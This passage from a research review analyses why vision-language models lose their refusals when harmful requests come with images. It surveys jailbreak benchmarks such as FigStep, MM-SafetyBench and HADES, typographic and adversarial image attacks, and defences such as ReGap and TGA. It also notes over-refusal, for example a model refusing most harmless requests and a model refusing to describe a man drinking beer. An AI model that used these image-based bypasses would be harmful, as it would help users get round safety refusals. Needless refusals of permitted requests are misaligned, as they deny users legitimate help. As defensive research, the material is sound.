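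Researchers can separate perception from judgement more directly by testing each. In *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, Qu, Backes and Zhang built UnsafeConcepts, a dataset of 1,567 images covering 75 unsafe concepts, including swastikas, assaults and sexual harassment. To test perception, they had eight models choose the concept in each image from four options. To test judgement, they asked questions such as whether the image was safe to view on social media. They also asked about the same concepts by name, with a blank image.

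| Model | Chose the right concept | Judged the image unsafe | Judged the named concept unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4V | 97% | 70% | 92% |
| LLaVA-13B | 95% | 58% | 95% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 95% | 42% | 93% |
| LLaVA-7B | 93% | 37% | 95% |
| CogVLM | 90% | 43% | 91% |

The other three models did badly on the multiple-choice questions, so we can't tell from their results whether they misperceived the images or misjudged them. The five in the table usually recognised the concept in an image, and usually called that concept unsafe when they read its name, but they often called the image safe.

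The perception scores exclude replies that gave no valid choice, often because the model refused. These made up 33.4% of replies across all eight models. The judgement test counted refusals as correct. This difference could exaggerate the gap between the two scores, but probably not by enough to explain it. Even if LLaVA-7B gave no valid choice for a third of the images, it would still have recognised the concept in about 62% of all the images, compared with the 37% it judged unsafe.

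A larger problem is that the multiple-choice questions tell the model what to look for. LLaVA-7B could identify cyberbullying when it was one of the options. But when asked whether the same kind of image suited an online forum, it described a person using a laptop and missed the insult written in the picture. So the model may recognise the harmful detail only when prompted. Sometimes it misidentifies what an image shows, as when it mistook a Confederate flag for the US flag.

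High scores on named concepts don't always reflect good judgement either. When Qu and colleagues described an acceptable use, such as showing an extremist symbol in a historical documentary, LLaVA-7B gave the right answer for only 6.5% of named concepts and 26.2% of images. It seems to react to alarming words whatever the context, and less reliably to images.

Qu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to improve LLaVA-7B's judgement. The model answered questions about safe and unsafe images, and a classifier rewarded answers that matched the correct label. Longer answers received a bonus to encourage explanations. The training also included the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. The table compares this method with fine-tuning on example answers and with training on pairs of better and worse answers.

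| Training | Unsafe images judged correctly | Harmless images judged correctly | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.0% | 96.2% | 70.8% |
| Example answers | 97.4% | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| Answer pairs | 31.3% | 98.3% | 65.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.4% | 92.2% | 68.7% |

Reinforcement learning gave the best balance, but the comparison favours it because the other two methods learned from answers built on a fixed template. More varied examples might have done less damage to general ability. The harmless images came from ImageNet, which mostly shows ordinary objects, so telling them from images of violence or hate didn't require fine distinctions. On a separate set of morally positive and negative images, accuracy rose only from 67.4% to 71.8%. The training taught the model to answer questions about safety, and a separate test is needed to show whether it would then refuse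 more harmful requests.

### Does the image's risk signal fade?

A model might recognise a dangerous object but not treat it as dangerous. *Risk Awareness Injection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happens because the image's vectors end up too far from the backbone's vectors for words such as "violence", so the risk signal is too weak to trigger a refusal. The paper calls this risk signal dilution.

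Researchers measured the similarity between image vectors and a set of unsafe words at each layer of Qwen2-VL, using inputs from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. Similarity was lower for successful jailbreaks than for refused inputs, and the difference was small in the early layers and largest at the end. But a language model transforms its vectors from layer to layer, so low similarity to the original word vectors deep in the network doesn't necessarily mean that information about the harm has been lost. The result is also a correlation, which may have arisen because the refused images were more obviously dangerous.

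Their remedy, Risk Awareness Injection, finds the few image vectors most similar to the vectors for unsafe words, and adds the word vectors to those image vectors before the first layer of the backbone. When LLaVA-1.6-7B was given requests about illegal activity as text in an image, this reportedly cut the attack success rate from 73.20% to zero. Zou and colleagues' method cut it to 21.96%.

The numbers for the competing methods are strangely regular, though. For both LLaVA-1.6-7B and DeepSeek-VL-7B, the rate listed for Zou and colleagues' method is 30% of the undefended rate in category after category, to within rounding. Three other defences stay at 90%, 92% and 45% of the undefended rate, and on DeepSeek-VL, Risk Awareness Injection itself stays at 15.3%. Separate experiments would almost never produce such constant ratios. Unless Wang and colleagues can explain them, these figures shouldn't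 count as evidence that one method is better than another.

### Tracing a safety judgement through the model

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, followed the danger signal from the image to the model's answer. They built pairs of inputs that differ in one small detail, using pictures and questions that are each harmless alone. In one pair, the question "Can I cross now?" comes with two pictures that differ only in the colour of a traffic light. In another, the same picture of a railing at a cliff edge comes with two questions, one about standing "behind" the railing and one about standing "beyond" it.

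They asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B whether each combination was safe. For the 60 pairs with altered images, they also tested whether the models could see the detail, for example by asking whether the light was red. The models identified the detail correctly in both pictures in 48 to 51 pairs, but correctly judged the safety of both in only 15 to 28.

Between them, the models judged 78 dangerous images safe, but in 61 of these cases they had correctly identified the dangerous detail. A model could get some of these identifications right by always giving the same answer, but in 54 cases it had also answered correctly for the safe version of the picture. Most of the failures therefore occurred after the model had recognised the dangerous detail. Two newer models had the same weakness. Gemma-4-26B correctly identified the dangerous detail in 25 of the 32 dangerous images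 it judged safe, and Muse-Glimmer-30B did so in 22 of 24.

To find where the signal was lost, they ran a model on the dangerous input and replaced its internal state at one place with the state from the safe input. They then measured

recovery = (P_patched − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe)

where each P is the probability that the model answers "safe". Suppose P is 0.1 for the dangerous input and 0.9 for the safe one. If replacing a state raises the dangerous input's P to 0.7, recovery is 0.75, so that state carries much of the information behind the verdict.

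The altered part of the image carried the danger signal in the early layers, the text after the image carried it in the middle layers, and the final token carried it later. Stopping the final token from attending to the image had little effect, but stopping the text after the image from doing so removed 44% to 76% of the difference between the safe and unsafe verdicts. Much of the signal therefore passes from the image to the text before it affects the answer.

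Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues examined cases where a model detected a danger but judged the input safe. The signal in the altered part of the image was as strong as in pairs the model judged correctly, but the vectors for the text after the image changed only 9–20% as much. When the researchers asked the model what the same pictures showed, the text vectors changed 75–85% as much. So the information could reach the text, but mostly didn't when the question was about safety. This is evidence, at least for these inputs, against the idea that the signal is already too weak in the image's own vectors.

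The study also tested whether the models use the information a probe finds. A single direction in the final token's state predicted the models' verdicts, including their mistakes, so it reflected what the models had concluded rather than hidden knowledge of the right answer. Removing this direction from the relevant layers eliminated at least 72% of the difference between safe and unsafe verdicts, while removing random directions had almost no effect, so the models were using it. Directions estimated from text changes and from image changes were nearly the same, which suggests that the models can reach the right verdict about a picture once the danger signal gets through. Strengthening the connection between the text and the most relevant parts of the image recovered 32 of 59 missed dangers, compared with at most 18 for the other methods tested.

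The models were asked to judge everyday hazards, such as whether it is safe to cross a road, not to provide harmful instructions. The results are good evidence that a model can perceive a scene correctly and still misjudge its safety, but they can't show how often a model judges a malicious request harmful and then answers it anyway.

### Different failures need different defences

The most likely failure depends on where the harm appears:

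| Input | Most likely failure | Suitable defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful text with any image | The model registers the harm but doesn't refuse | Strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing |
| Harmless text with a harmful image | The model sees the content but doesn't judge it harmful, or overlooks it | Train the model to judge images, or describe the image in words first |
| Harmless text and a harmless image that are dangerous together | The model sees the detail but doesn't apply it to the request | Train on closely matched safe and dangerous pairs, or strengthen the connection between image and text |

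The evidence is strongest for the last row, where researchers tested perception separately and traced the signal through the model. For harmful text, the interventions clearly show that an image can switch off refusal, but nobody has yet shown in the same experiment that the model's judgement of harm stays intact. When the text is shown in an image, it is harder to tell whether the model misses the harm or sees it and fails to refuse. Models can often read such text well enough to answer, but it isn't clear whether they register its harm as strongly as when a user types it.

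Using the wrong defence could waste effort or make the model less useful. Chua and colleagues fine-tune text-only language models so that their harmfulness and refusal directions work together. A similar method might help a vision-language model that recognises harm but doesn't refuse. It would do little for one that classifies a photograph of a weapon as harmless, because there would be no harm signal to connect to refusal. Making that model more likely to refuse in general would stop some harmful answers, but it would also block harmless questions about pictures, since the model still couldn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

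## Does the mismatch begin in pre-training, and can pre-training be changed to reduce it?

Developers could try to prevent the loss of refusals instead of restoring them afterwards. The backbone already refuses many typed requests. If training made the model represent a photograph of a weapon and the words for that weapon similarly enough, the same refusals might work on the photograph, and developers would not need to collect harmful images. Two methods, ReGap and text-guided alignment, attempt this while the model learns to use images. Other researchers build safety into the backbone's own pre-training.

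### Measuring the modality gap

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate*, proposed a way to measure the modality gap inside the backbone. They wanted to predict a model's performance on visual tasks before paying for its full training, and did no safety tests. Their Modality Integration Rate, or MIR, is

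MIR = log Σₖ FID(ω(αₖVₖ), ω(αₖTₖ))

Vₖ and Tₖ are the sets of image and text vectors at layer k. The factor αₖ rescales both sets so that the text vectors have an average length of 1. Without it, the deeper layers would dominate the sum because their vectors are longer. The function ω removes vectors of extreme length, and FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how far apart the two remaining sets are:

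FID = ‖μ_V − μ_T‖² + Tr[C_V + C_T − 2(C_V C_T)^½]

The first term is the squared distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. The second compares the covariances C_V and C_T, which describe how each set spreads around its average. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If every vector were a single number, FID would reduce to (μ_V − μ_T)² + (σ_V − σ_T)², where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. For example, if the images had mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and the text had mean 1 and standard deviation 1, FID would be 4 + 1 = 5. Despite the measure's name, a lower MIR means better integration.

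In most models Huang and colleagues examined, the gap was largest in the first few layers and narrowed towards the middle ones. MIR also barely changed when they replaced the images' captions with unrelated news text. It therefore measures whether images in general resemble text in general, and a model could have a low MIR even if its vectors for a picture of a rifle were no closer to the word "rifle" than to "umbrella".

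Researchers first described a modality gap in contrastive models such as CLIP. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) credits the first description to Liang and colleagues in 2022 and lists competing explanations, including random initialisation, the contrastive loss, insufficient training and an imbalance of information in the data. It also notes that narrowing the gap after training can make a model worse at other tasks.

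### Do models with a larger gap give more harmful answers?

Yang and colleagues compared MIR with the unsafe rate on harmful HADES prompts paired with web images. The correlation was 0.71 for MIR measured after fine-tuning and 0.78 for MIR measured after pre-training. MIR at the two stages correlated at 0.93, and they conclude that the gap it measures arises in pre-training and persists. "Pre-training" here means the projector's caption training, which is tiny compared with the backbone's own pre-training.

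These correlations rest on very few models. The paper refers to five models but names four, and its appendix lists these five checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | MIR after pre-training | MIR after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-7B-LoRA | 3.35 | 3.81 |
| LLaVA-7B | 3.35 | 3.09 |
| LLaVA-13B-LoRA | 2.69 | 2.80 |
| LLaVA-13B | 2.69 | 2.71 |
| ShareGPT4V | 2.48 | 2.53 |

There are only three distinct pre-training values. With five independent models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and these models aren't independent. The correlation between the two stages in the table is about 0.86, so the published 0.93 probably comes from a slightly different set.

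Fine-tuning matters too. The two 7B models start from the same gap, but it shrinks to 3.09 in one and grows to 3.81 in the other. The second model was fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the backbone's weights. Model size could also explain part of the correlation between the gap and safety, since both 13B models have smaller gaps than the 7B ones. Researchers have to change the gap and test the same model again to find out whether it causes harmful answers.

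### How ReGap reduces the gap

Yang and colleagues did this with ReGap, which adds a second term to the caption loss. MIR itself would be a poor training target because the matrix square root is expensive and numerically unstable. They use the average squared distance between every image vector v and every text vector t from the same image-caption pair:

L_sim = (1/mn) Σₐ Σ_b ‖vₐ − t_b‖²

LLaVA has m = 576 image vectors per picture, and n is the number of text tokens. The distance term is much larger than the caption loss and could swamp it, so the full loss is

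L_total = L_caption + α L_sim

The researchers set α to L_caption / L_sim during a short warm-up and then keep it fixed. If the caption loss were 3 and the distance term 600, α would be 0.005, and both terms would start with equal influence.

ReGap acts on the vectors that enter the backbone's first layer. These vectors are the direct output of the projector, the only part that changes during caption training. Without ReGap, image vectors in LLaVA were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from each other. ReGap reduced this distance at the first layer and in deeper layers, and the distance stayed smaller after fine-tuning.

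Yang and colleagues say that the term enforces fine-grained matching between images and text, but the algebra suggests otherwise. The average squared distance splits exactly into three parts:

L_sim = ‖μ_V − μ_T‖² + S_V + S_T

S_V and S_T are the average squared distances of the image and text vectors from their own means. The text vectors are frozen, so training can only move the average image vector towards the caption's average and pull the image vectors closer together. The distance term would be smallest if all 576 image vectors were identical. The caption loss prevents this because the model still has to describe the picture. However, the added term does not match the patch that shows a rifle to the word "rifle".

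Applying the term elsewhere worked less well:

| Where the term applied | Unsafe rate, web images | Unsafe rate, original HADES images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 68.3% | 68.1% |
| Input layer | 52.0% | 63.2% |
| First three layers | 63.2% | 70.6% |
| Last layer | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| During fine-tuning | 67.0% | 65.2% |

During fine-tuning, the term could make the model collapse and produce no useful output.

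### How much safety does ReGap recover?

The main test used LLaVA-1.5-7B-LoRA. The text-only column gives the unsafe rate of its backbone, Vicuna-7B.

| Test inputs | Text only | With images | With images and ReGap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HADES, original images | 26.1% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| HADES, adversarial images | 26.1% | 59.1% | 48.0% |
| HADES, web images | 26.1% | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench, pictures | 2.6% | 31.4% | 29.8% |
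| MM-SafetyBench, text in images | 2.6% | 30.4% | 25.9% |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 2.6% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| FigStep, text in images | 0.5% | 59.0% | 58.8% |
| Average | 12.4% | 50.4% | 44.8% |

Adding images raised the average unsafe rate by 38 points, and ReGap reversed 5.6 points of that increase, or about 15%. The unsafe rate fell by an average of 10.8 points on the three HADES sets, where the typed prompt is harmful, but by only 1.6 on the other four, where the harm is in the image. ReGap therefore seems to make images interfere less with refusals of typed requests, but does little to help the model refuse a request it has to read from a picture.

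The remaining failures are hard to explain by the overall distance between image and text vectors alone. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* paired harmful images with harmless questions. Nine of ten models refused fewer than 26% of these inputs, but refusal rates for images containing harmful text ranged from 10% to 60%. Photographs and pictures of text both enter the backbone as image vectors, so whether the model can put an image's content into words seems to matter as well as the distance.

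Results for MoCa also cast doubt on a simple link between the gap and safety. Huang and colleagues designed this method to improve visual performance by rescaling and shifting the image vectors after each layer. It lowered LLaVA's MIR from 3.37 to 3.16. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it cut the unsafe rate on HADES web images to 50.8%, slightly below ReGap's 52.0%, but slightly raised it on FigStep. Both methods helped most when a harmful typed prompt came with a web image, and neither helped LLaVA much with harmful requests shown as text in the image.

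Results on other models were better, though harder to interpret. ReGap cut ShareGPT4V's average unsafe rate from 39.5% to 30.6% and its FigStep rate from 46.9% to 35.1%. MiniGPT-4's unsafe rate on HADES fell from 54.4% to 30.1%, but the researchers had only part of its training data, and the model couldn't give meaningful answers on the other two test sets.

ReGap worked best with SimCLIP, an image encoder trained to give clean and adversarially altered images similar vectors. SimCLIP alone lowered LLaVA's average unsafe rate to 44.2%, and the two together lowered it to 33.5%. The combination also lowered the unsafe rate on FigStep to 44.0%, although neither method alone had reduced it by more than about two points. This may be because the combined model reads text in images less well, which would make it safer only by making it less able. Yang and colleagues report general ability only for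 ReGap without SimCLIP, so their results can't rule this out.

ReGap slightly lowered LLaVA's average score on ten visual tests, from 47.1 to 46.5. (The averages printed in the paper, 49.6 and 48.5, don't match its own columns.) The largest drop, from 58.2 to 55.6, was on questions that require reading text in images. We might expect this from a term that pulls image vectors together.

Later work suggests that changing the projector's training would have a limited effect. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that this stage mostly aligns images and text coarsely, and that 10% to 20% of a standard caption dataset gives most of the benefit. Setting the projector's weights from summary statistics of image and text vectors, without any training on image-caption pairs, worked nearly as well as training them. If the stage mainly makes image vectors usable by the backbone,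 changing it is unlikely to teach the model which pictures are dangerous.

*One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) argues that the modality gap has no single consequence or remedy, because its effect depends on how a model uses the vectors. The experiments in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* fit this view, since the same blank image made some models more likely to refuse and others less likely.

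### Matching an image to its own description

Xu and colleagues compared 20,531 harmful images with captions of the same images, trying to match each caption to its image in meaning. They found a large difference in defence success rates. For guns, LLaVA-1.6's rate was 51.9% with captions and 2.0% with images, and Qwen-VL-Chat's was 86.9% with captions and 5.7% with images.

To find where refusal starts, they converted the model's state at each layer into word probabilities and looked for the first layer where the probability of words such as "sorry" rose the most. Blocking attention to the harmful words at those layers damaged refusals of text more than blocking it at other layers. At the same layers, an image's average state was not very similar to that of its caption. Adding the caption's average state to the image vectors there made the model refuse more harmful images. This shows that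 the refusal mechanism still works when it gets the right signal. However, the added state also contains the caption's harmful content, so the experiment doesn't prove that poor alignment between images and captions caused the original failure.

Their remedy, text-guided alignment or TGA, uses two texts for each training image. One is a caption written by another vision-language model, and the other is a related sentence retrieved from a large collection. At each layer, let I, C and R be the average vectors for the image, the caption and the retrieved text. TGA adds this to the usual loss:

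−cos(I, C) + log[1 + e^(cos(R, C) − cos(I, C))]

The first part of the loss rewards similarity between the image and its caption. The second adds a penalty that grows when the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the image is. If the cosine similarity to the caption is 0.6 for the retrieved text and 0.4 for the image, the loss is about 0.40. Raising the image's similarity to 0.8 lowers the loss to about −0.20. This loss trains the projector during caption training and the whole model during instruction tuning.

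The table gives defence success rates for text-only Mistral-7B on captions, and for LLaVA-1.6 and TGA, both with Mistral-7B as their backbone, on images.

| Content | Backbone, captions | LLaVA-1.6, images | TGA, images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guns | 52.5% | 2.0% | 30.8% |
| Knives | 45.9% | 1.2% | 29.4% |
| Insulting gestures | 43.2% | 0.8% | 22.7% |
| Alcohol | 32.5% | 0.3% | 17.9% |
| Pornography | 27.5% | 1.1% | 20.7% |
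| Cigarettes | 22.6% | 0.2% | 17.3% |
| Blood | 12.3% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Average | 33.8% | 0.9% | 21.2% |

TGA's average is about 63% of the backbone's, compared with under 3% for LLaVA-1.6. This is much better evidence than ReGap's result on FigStep that text refusals can carry over to images, though the two papers use different tests. But stronger text refusals didn't carry over on their own. When Xu and colleagues gave a backbone extra safety training on text and then trained it on images in the usual way, its success rate on guns was only 10.9%.

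TGA needs no images labelled as harmful, but it does use safety data, because the collection of texts it retrieves from includes 5,000 harmful ones. The full method also supplies a retrieved text when the model answers, so some refusals may be responses to harmful retrieved text. This can't fully explain the results. Even without retrieval, TGA beat LLaVA-1.5, and giving retrieved text to LLaVA-1.5 hardly helped.

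A bigger concern is that the model may learn to refuse harmless pictures. The test asks it to describe pictures, and one of TGA's successes is a refusal to describe a man drinking beer. General visual scores stayed about the same or improved, but those tests don't measure refusals of harmless pictures that resemble harmful ones. In the same paper, an image filter trained on harmful and normal pictures scored 40.2%, against 21.1% for TGA, so a developer who has such pictures might do better by using them directly. The paper also reports success against role-play attacks, but for all seven models those figures are identical to the overall scores in the filter comparison, so they look like a copying error and shouldn't count as evidence.

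ReGap's loss term failed in deeper layers and during fine-tuning, but TGA works in both cases. This may be because TGA's loss compares average directions, so individual patches can still differ, while ReGap's penalises the distance of every patch from every word. Nobody has tested the two losses under the same conditions.

### Putting safety into the pre-training data

Both methods assume that the backbone's own refusals are worth carrying over. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to make such refusals more robust by changing the text used to pre-train a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5, rewrote mildly harmful passages to explain the risks, and turned the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses. They also made educational texts about ethics from those conversations.

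All the models then had ordinary safety training, after which their attack success rates were close to zero. The researchers next fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems, which is known to weaken refusals, and tested them again:

| Pre-training text | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
| --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest and rewritten text | 33.6% |
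| The above plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The above plus moral education | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text made the model slightly worse, perhaps because it never learned what harmful requests look like, but explaining the harm helped. The rate fell to about 8% when the researchers also marked harmful passages with a special tag during pre-training and, when generating answers, discarded continuations likely to lead to the tag. Introducing the tag only during instruction tuning left the rate at about 30%. So early training can make safety more durable, at least in a small model.

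Starting safety measures at the beginning of pre-training isn't always best. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) started the same measures after 0%, 20% or 60% of pre-training, using only safe text before that point. With ordinary generation, starting at 20% or 60% usually gave the safest models. But a linear probe could best separate safe from harmful text using the internal states of models that started at 0%. Recognising harm better was not enough to make a model behave most safely, much as some vision-language models detect danger but still answer.

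Filtering can also be used to keep a model from learning dangerous information. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering pre-training data makes open models harder to tamper with and more resistant to jailbreaks. A model that never learned the information can't supply it, whether the request arrives as text or as an image, although later training on image-text pairs could put some of it back. Developers do filter, but often by broad category. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work.

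### Do these measures protect image inputs?

Maini et al. and Sam et al. tested only text. *No Safe Dose* (2026) studied filtered pre-training for models that generate images, so it measured harmful outputs instead of harmful inputs. Even a model trained on 1.49 million real images that a classifier had labelled safe produced unsafe pictures 23.1% of the time. Fine-tuning on safe data raised the rate of unsafe pictures in every condition, so later training may undo the benefit of filtering.

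Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, removed unsafe text and images from LLaVA's caption and instruction data, leaving almost nothing harmful. They then used the remaining data to turn Llama-2-Chat-7B into a vision-language model. Attacks on the resulting model succeeded 96.2% of the time on image tests. On text tests, the success rate rose from 10.4% before the adaptation to 54.4% after it. Filtering the image-text data is not enough to preserve refusals.

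The text result conflicts with Xu and colleagues' finding that three vision-language models refused harmful text about as often as their backbones. The tests differ, since Lee and colleagues included jailbreak prompts, which may expose weaker refusals. Llama-2-Chat was also overcautious. It refused 68% of the harmless requests in a test of over-refusal, and this fell to 19.6% after training on images, so part of what it lost was excessive caution. The 96.2% may also be inflated, because a related classifier in Zhang and colleagues' study rated 61% of LLaVA-1.5's answers on MM-SafetyBench as harmless.

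Lee and colleagues also added safety examples containing images to the instruction data. This cut the attack success rate to 3.1% on images but only to 44.8% on text, so refusals learned from images did not fully restore the text refusals the model had lost.

Training on images and text together from the start might avoid some of these problems, because visual training would not come after text-only refusal training and erode it. It might also narrow the gap. Huang and colleagues lowered MIR from 3.00 to 2.66 by training the whole backbone along with the projector, instead of the projector alone. But the backbone had still learned from text first, and they didn't measure refusals. None of these studies tests whether joint pre-training makes refusals carry over better. A fair test would train two models on the same data, introducing images early in one and late in the other, then give both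 the same safety training on text and compare how many refusals each loses when a request comes with an image.

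## How far does safety training on images carry over to images it did not include?

On the coverage account, refusals fail because safety training left out many kinds of image. Its main prediction is that adding examples of one kind should restore refusals for that kind and help less with images that resemble it less. If instead instruction tuning has made the model answer questions about pictures too readily, adding refusals for almost any images should help. And if the model learns to refuse in response to a superficial cue, the benefit should depend on that cue rather than on the kind of image.

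### Training on text in images

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each on 500 harmful requests shown as text in images, with refusals as the target answers. The text looked uniform across one copy's training images and more varied across the other's. They also trained both copies on some harmless examples to limit over-refusal. The table gives the attack success rate on three tests of 50 inputs each.

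| Test inputs | No added training | Trained on uniform text in images | Trained on varied text in images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform text in images | 48% | 2% | 8% |
| Varied text in images | 60% | 26% | 4% |
| Rearranged pictures | 50% | 32% | 30% |

As predicted, each copy improved most on the form it had trained on, less on the other form of text, and least on rearranged pictures. Training on varied text also carried over better to uniform text than the reverse, as we would expect if more varied data covers more of the possible inputs.

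Each test used 50 inputs, so the smaller changes are uncertain. The fall from 50% to 32%, or from 25 harmful answers to 16, could be due to chance. On uniform text, harmful answers fell from 24 to 1, and the difference between the two falls is too large to be due to chance.

A bigger problem is that the third test also changed the requests. The first two tests used new requests from the same collection as the training data, but the rearranged pictures came from MM-SafetyBench, which has many political and advice questions. The weak carry-over might therefore reflect unfamiliar subjects as well as unfamiliar images. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison did not control for content. They also measured only harmful answers, so the copies may have improved partly by refusing more requests of every kind.

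### The same requests in 24 forms

A cleaner test would keep the requests the same and change only their form. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) made 24 versions of each of 972 harmful requests, using typed text, images, video, speech and combinations of these. They tested 11 models that accept text, images, video and sound.

They also tried to separate safety from misunderstanding. For each input, they asked the model a harmless question about what the input contained, and five judge models decided whether its description matched the original request. They then calculated a conditional attack success rate:

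C-ASR = harmful answers to understood inputs / all understood inputs

If a model understands 800 of 1,000 inputs and gives harmful answers to 200 of those, its C-ASR is 25%, compared with 20% when all 1,000 inputs are counted. Counting only the understood inputs removes I from the earlier formula for altered images, A = I(1 − r)q, and leaves (1 − r)q. But a model that refuses to describe a harmful input presumably counts as not understanding it, so C-ASR may leave out some of the model's most cautious behaviour.

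Models differed widely in how consistently they refused when inputs combined sound, vision and text. Gemini-2.5-Pro's average C-ASR rose from 7.3% for inputs of a single type to 11.3% for these combinations. The average for MiniCPM-o-2.6, an open model, rose from 17.6% to 60.2%.

Pan and colleagues then gave MiniCPM-o-2.6 additional safety training, using two text datasets (HH-Harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF) and two datasets of images with text (VLGuard and SPA-VL). This table shows its C-ASR on four kinds of input:

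| Training data | Typed text | Text in an image | Speech | Text in an image, with speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
| HH-Harmless | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.8% | 50.4% | 36.5% | 51.8% |
| VLGuard | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |
| SPA-VL | 5.7% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 20.1% |

Pan and colleagues combined C-ASR with the refusal rate in a safety score from 0 to 1, then calculated how much of the possible gain came from training on each dataset. Training on VLGuard raised the score for text in images from 0.29 to 0.78, which is 69% of the possible gain of 0.71. On the other inputs, it produced 48% to 57% of the possible gain. Training on HH-Harmless produced 48% on typed text but only 25% to 37% elsewhere. The researchers call this a "diagonal effect" because the largest gains appear where the training and test inputs match.

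The rest of the table fits the coverage account less well. VLGuard contains no speech, yet it lowered C-ASR on speech by about two-thirds, more than either text dataset did. It also worked as well as HH-Harmless on typed text. Either refusals learned from images carry over unusually well, or VLGuard and SPA-VL are better training data.

In a further experiment, Pan and colleagues converted the HH-Harmless and VLGuard examples into four forms and trained a separate copy of the model on each. Training on the same form used in the test improved safety only slightly more than training on the original data. This further suggests that missing forms are not the main problem, because supplying them should otherwise have made a much larger difference. The gain was smallest for inputs that combined images, speech and text, and Pan and colleagues conclude that these inputs are inherently harder. However,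 all of these training results come from a single model.

### Using a different layer of the image encoder

Safety training can also leave out some of the vectors that the image encoder produces. LLaVA-1.5's image encoder has 24 layers, and during training the backbone receives vectors only from the second-to-last one. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) gave the backbone vectors from other layers instead. They paired harmful typed requests with harmless images, so changing the layer did not change the request.

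The model could often still write coherent answers, but it answered requests that it had refused when given the usual vectors. Outside users can't make this change to a deployed model, but it matters to developers, who may skip layers to save computation or combine vectors from several layers to improve performance.

The worst layers differ between the paper's two sets of success rates. Llama Guard produced the first set, and the second appears to come from human raters.

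| Layers used | Llama Guard | Second measurement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–8 | 75.4% | 29.5% |
| 9–16 | 70.0% | 55.1% |
| 17–24 | 48.5% | 66.0% |

Vectors from the early layers sometimes lead to incomplete or incoherent answers, which may count differently in the two judgements. The last group also includes the layer the model normally uses, so these averages don't show how much switching away from it reduces refusal.

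Bachu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on vectors from those layers. This lowered the average success rate from 64.6% to 38.0% on the first measurement and from 50.2% to 16.7% on the second, without increasing refusals of harmless requests. Fine-tuning on example answers helped less, lowering the average on the first measurement only to 55.1%.

They conclude that safety training covers only the encoder layer it used. The results fit that view but don't establish it, because LLaVA-1.5 had no dedicated safety training on images. The refusals that failed to carry over were inherited from its text backbone. A direct test would be to train the model to refuse when given vectors from one layer, then measure its refusals when given vectors from another.

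### Refusals attached to harmless images

The coverage account implies that safety data should include harmful images. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, tested this by changing one feature of VLGuard at a time. Replacing its images with random harmless ones hardly affected the results for three of the four models. For the fourth, it raised the attack success rate on FigStep from zero to 38.4%. Replacing the detailed explanations in the refusals with a single apology also made little difference.

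They then removed all the harmful content. They took 2,000 conversations about medical images, replaced one answer in each with a refusal, and mixed these with 5,000 ordinary examples. The questions were harmless, so the model could not learn from this data which requests to refuse. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking typed requests that the model answered.

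| Fine-tuning data | Attack success, MM-SafetyBench | Attack success, FigStep | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.4% | 100% | 92.0% |
| VLGuard and ordinary examples | 0.2% | 0% | 77.2% |
| The same, with harmless images | 0.2% | 0% | 79.2% |
| VLGuard alone | under 0.1% | 0% | 52.0% |
| Refused medical questions and ordinary examples | 5.6% | 0.2% | 90.4% |

Refusals made up 29% of the medical mixture, so a model that had learned to refuse at random would have refused about 29% of all inputs, and about 70% of attacks would still have succeeded. Instead, the model refused nearly all the harmful inputs and answered 88% to 99.9% of ordinary questions about images. Wang and colleagues infer that the model could still tell which requests were harmful, but that instruction tuning had taught it to answer every question that came with a picture.

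This is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse these test inputs without training on harmful images, but weaker evidence that the model was judging harm. The success rates match a test on all 1,680 MM-SafetyBench questions, including the 708 on politics and professional advice, many of which are harmless. At a rate of 5.6%, the model failed to refuse only 94 questions. Even if all 94 were among those 708, the model would still have refused 87% of the political and advice questions.

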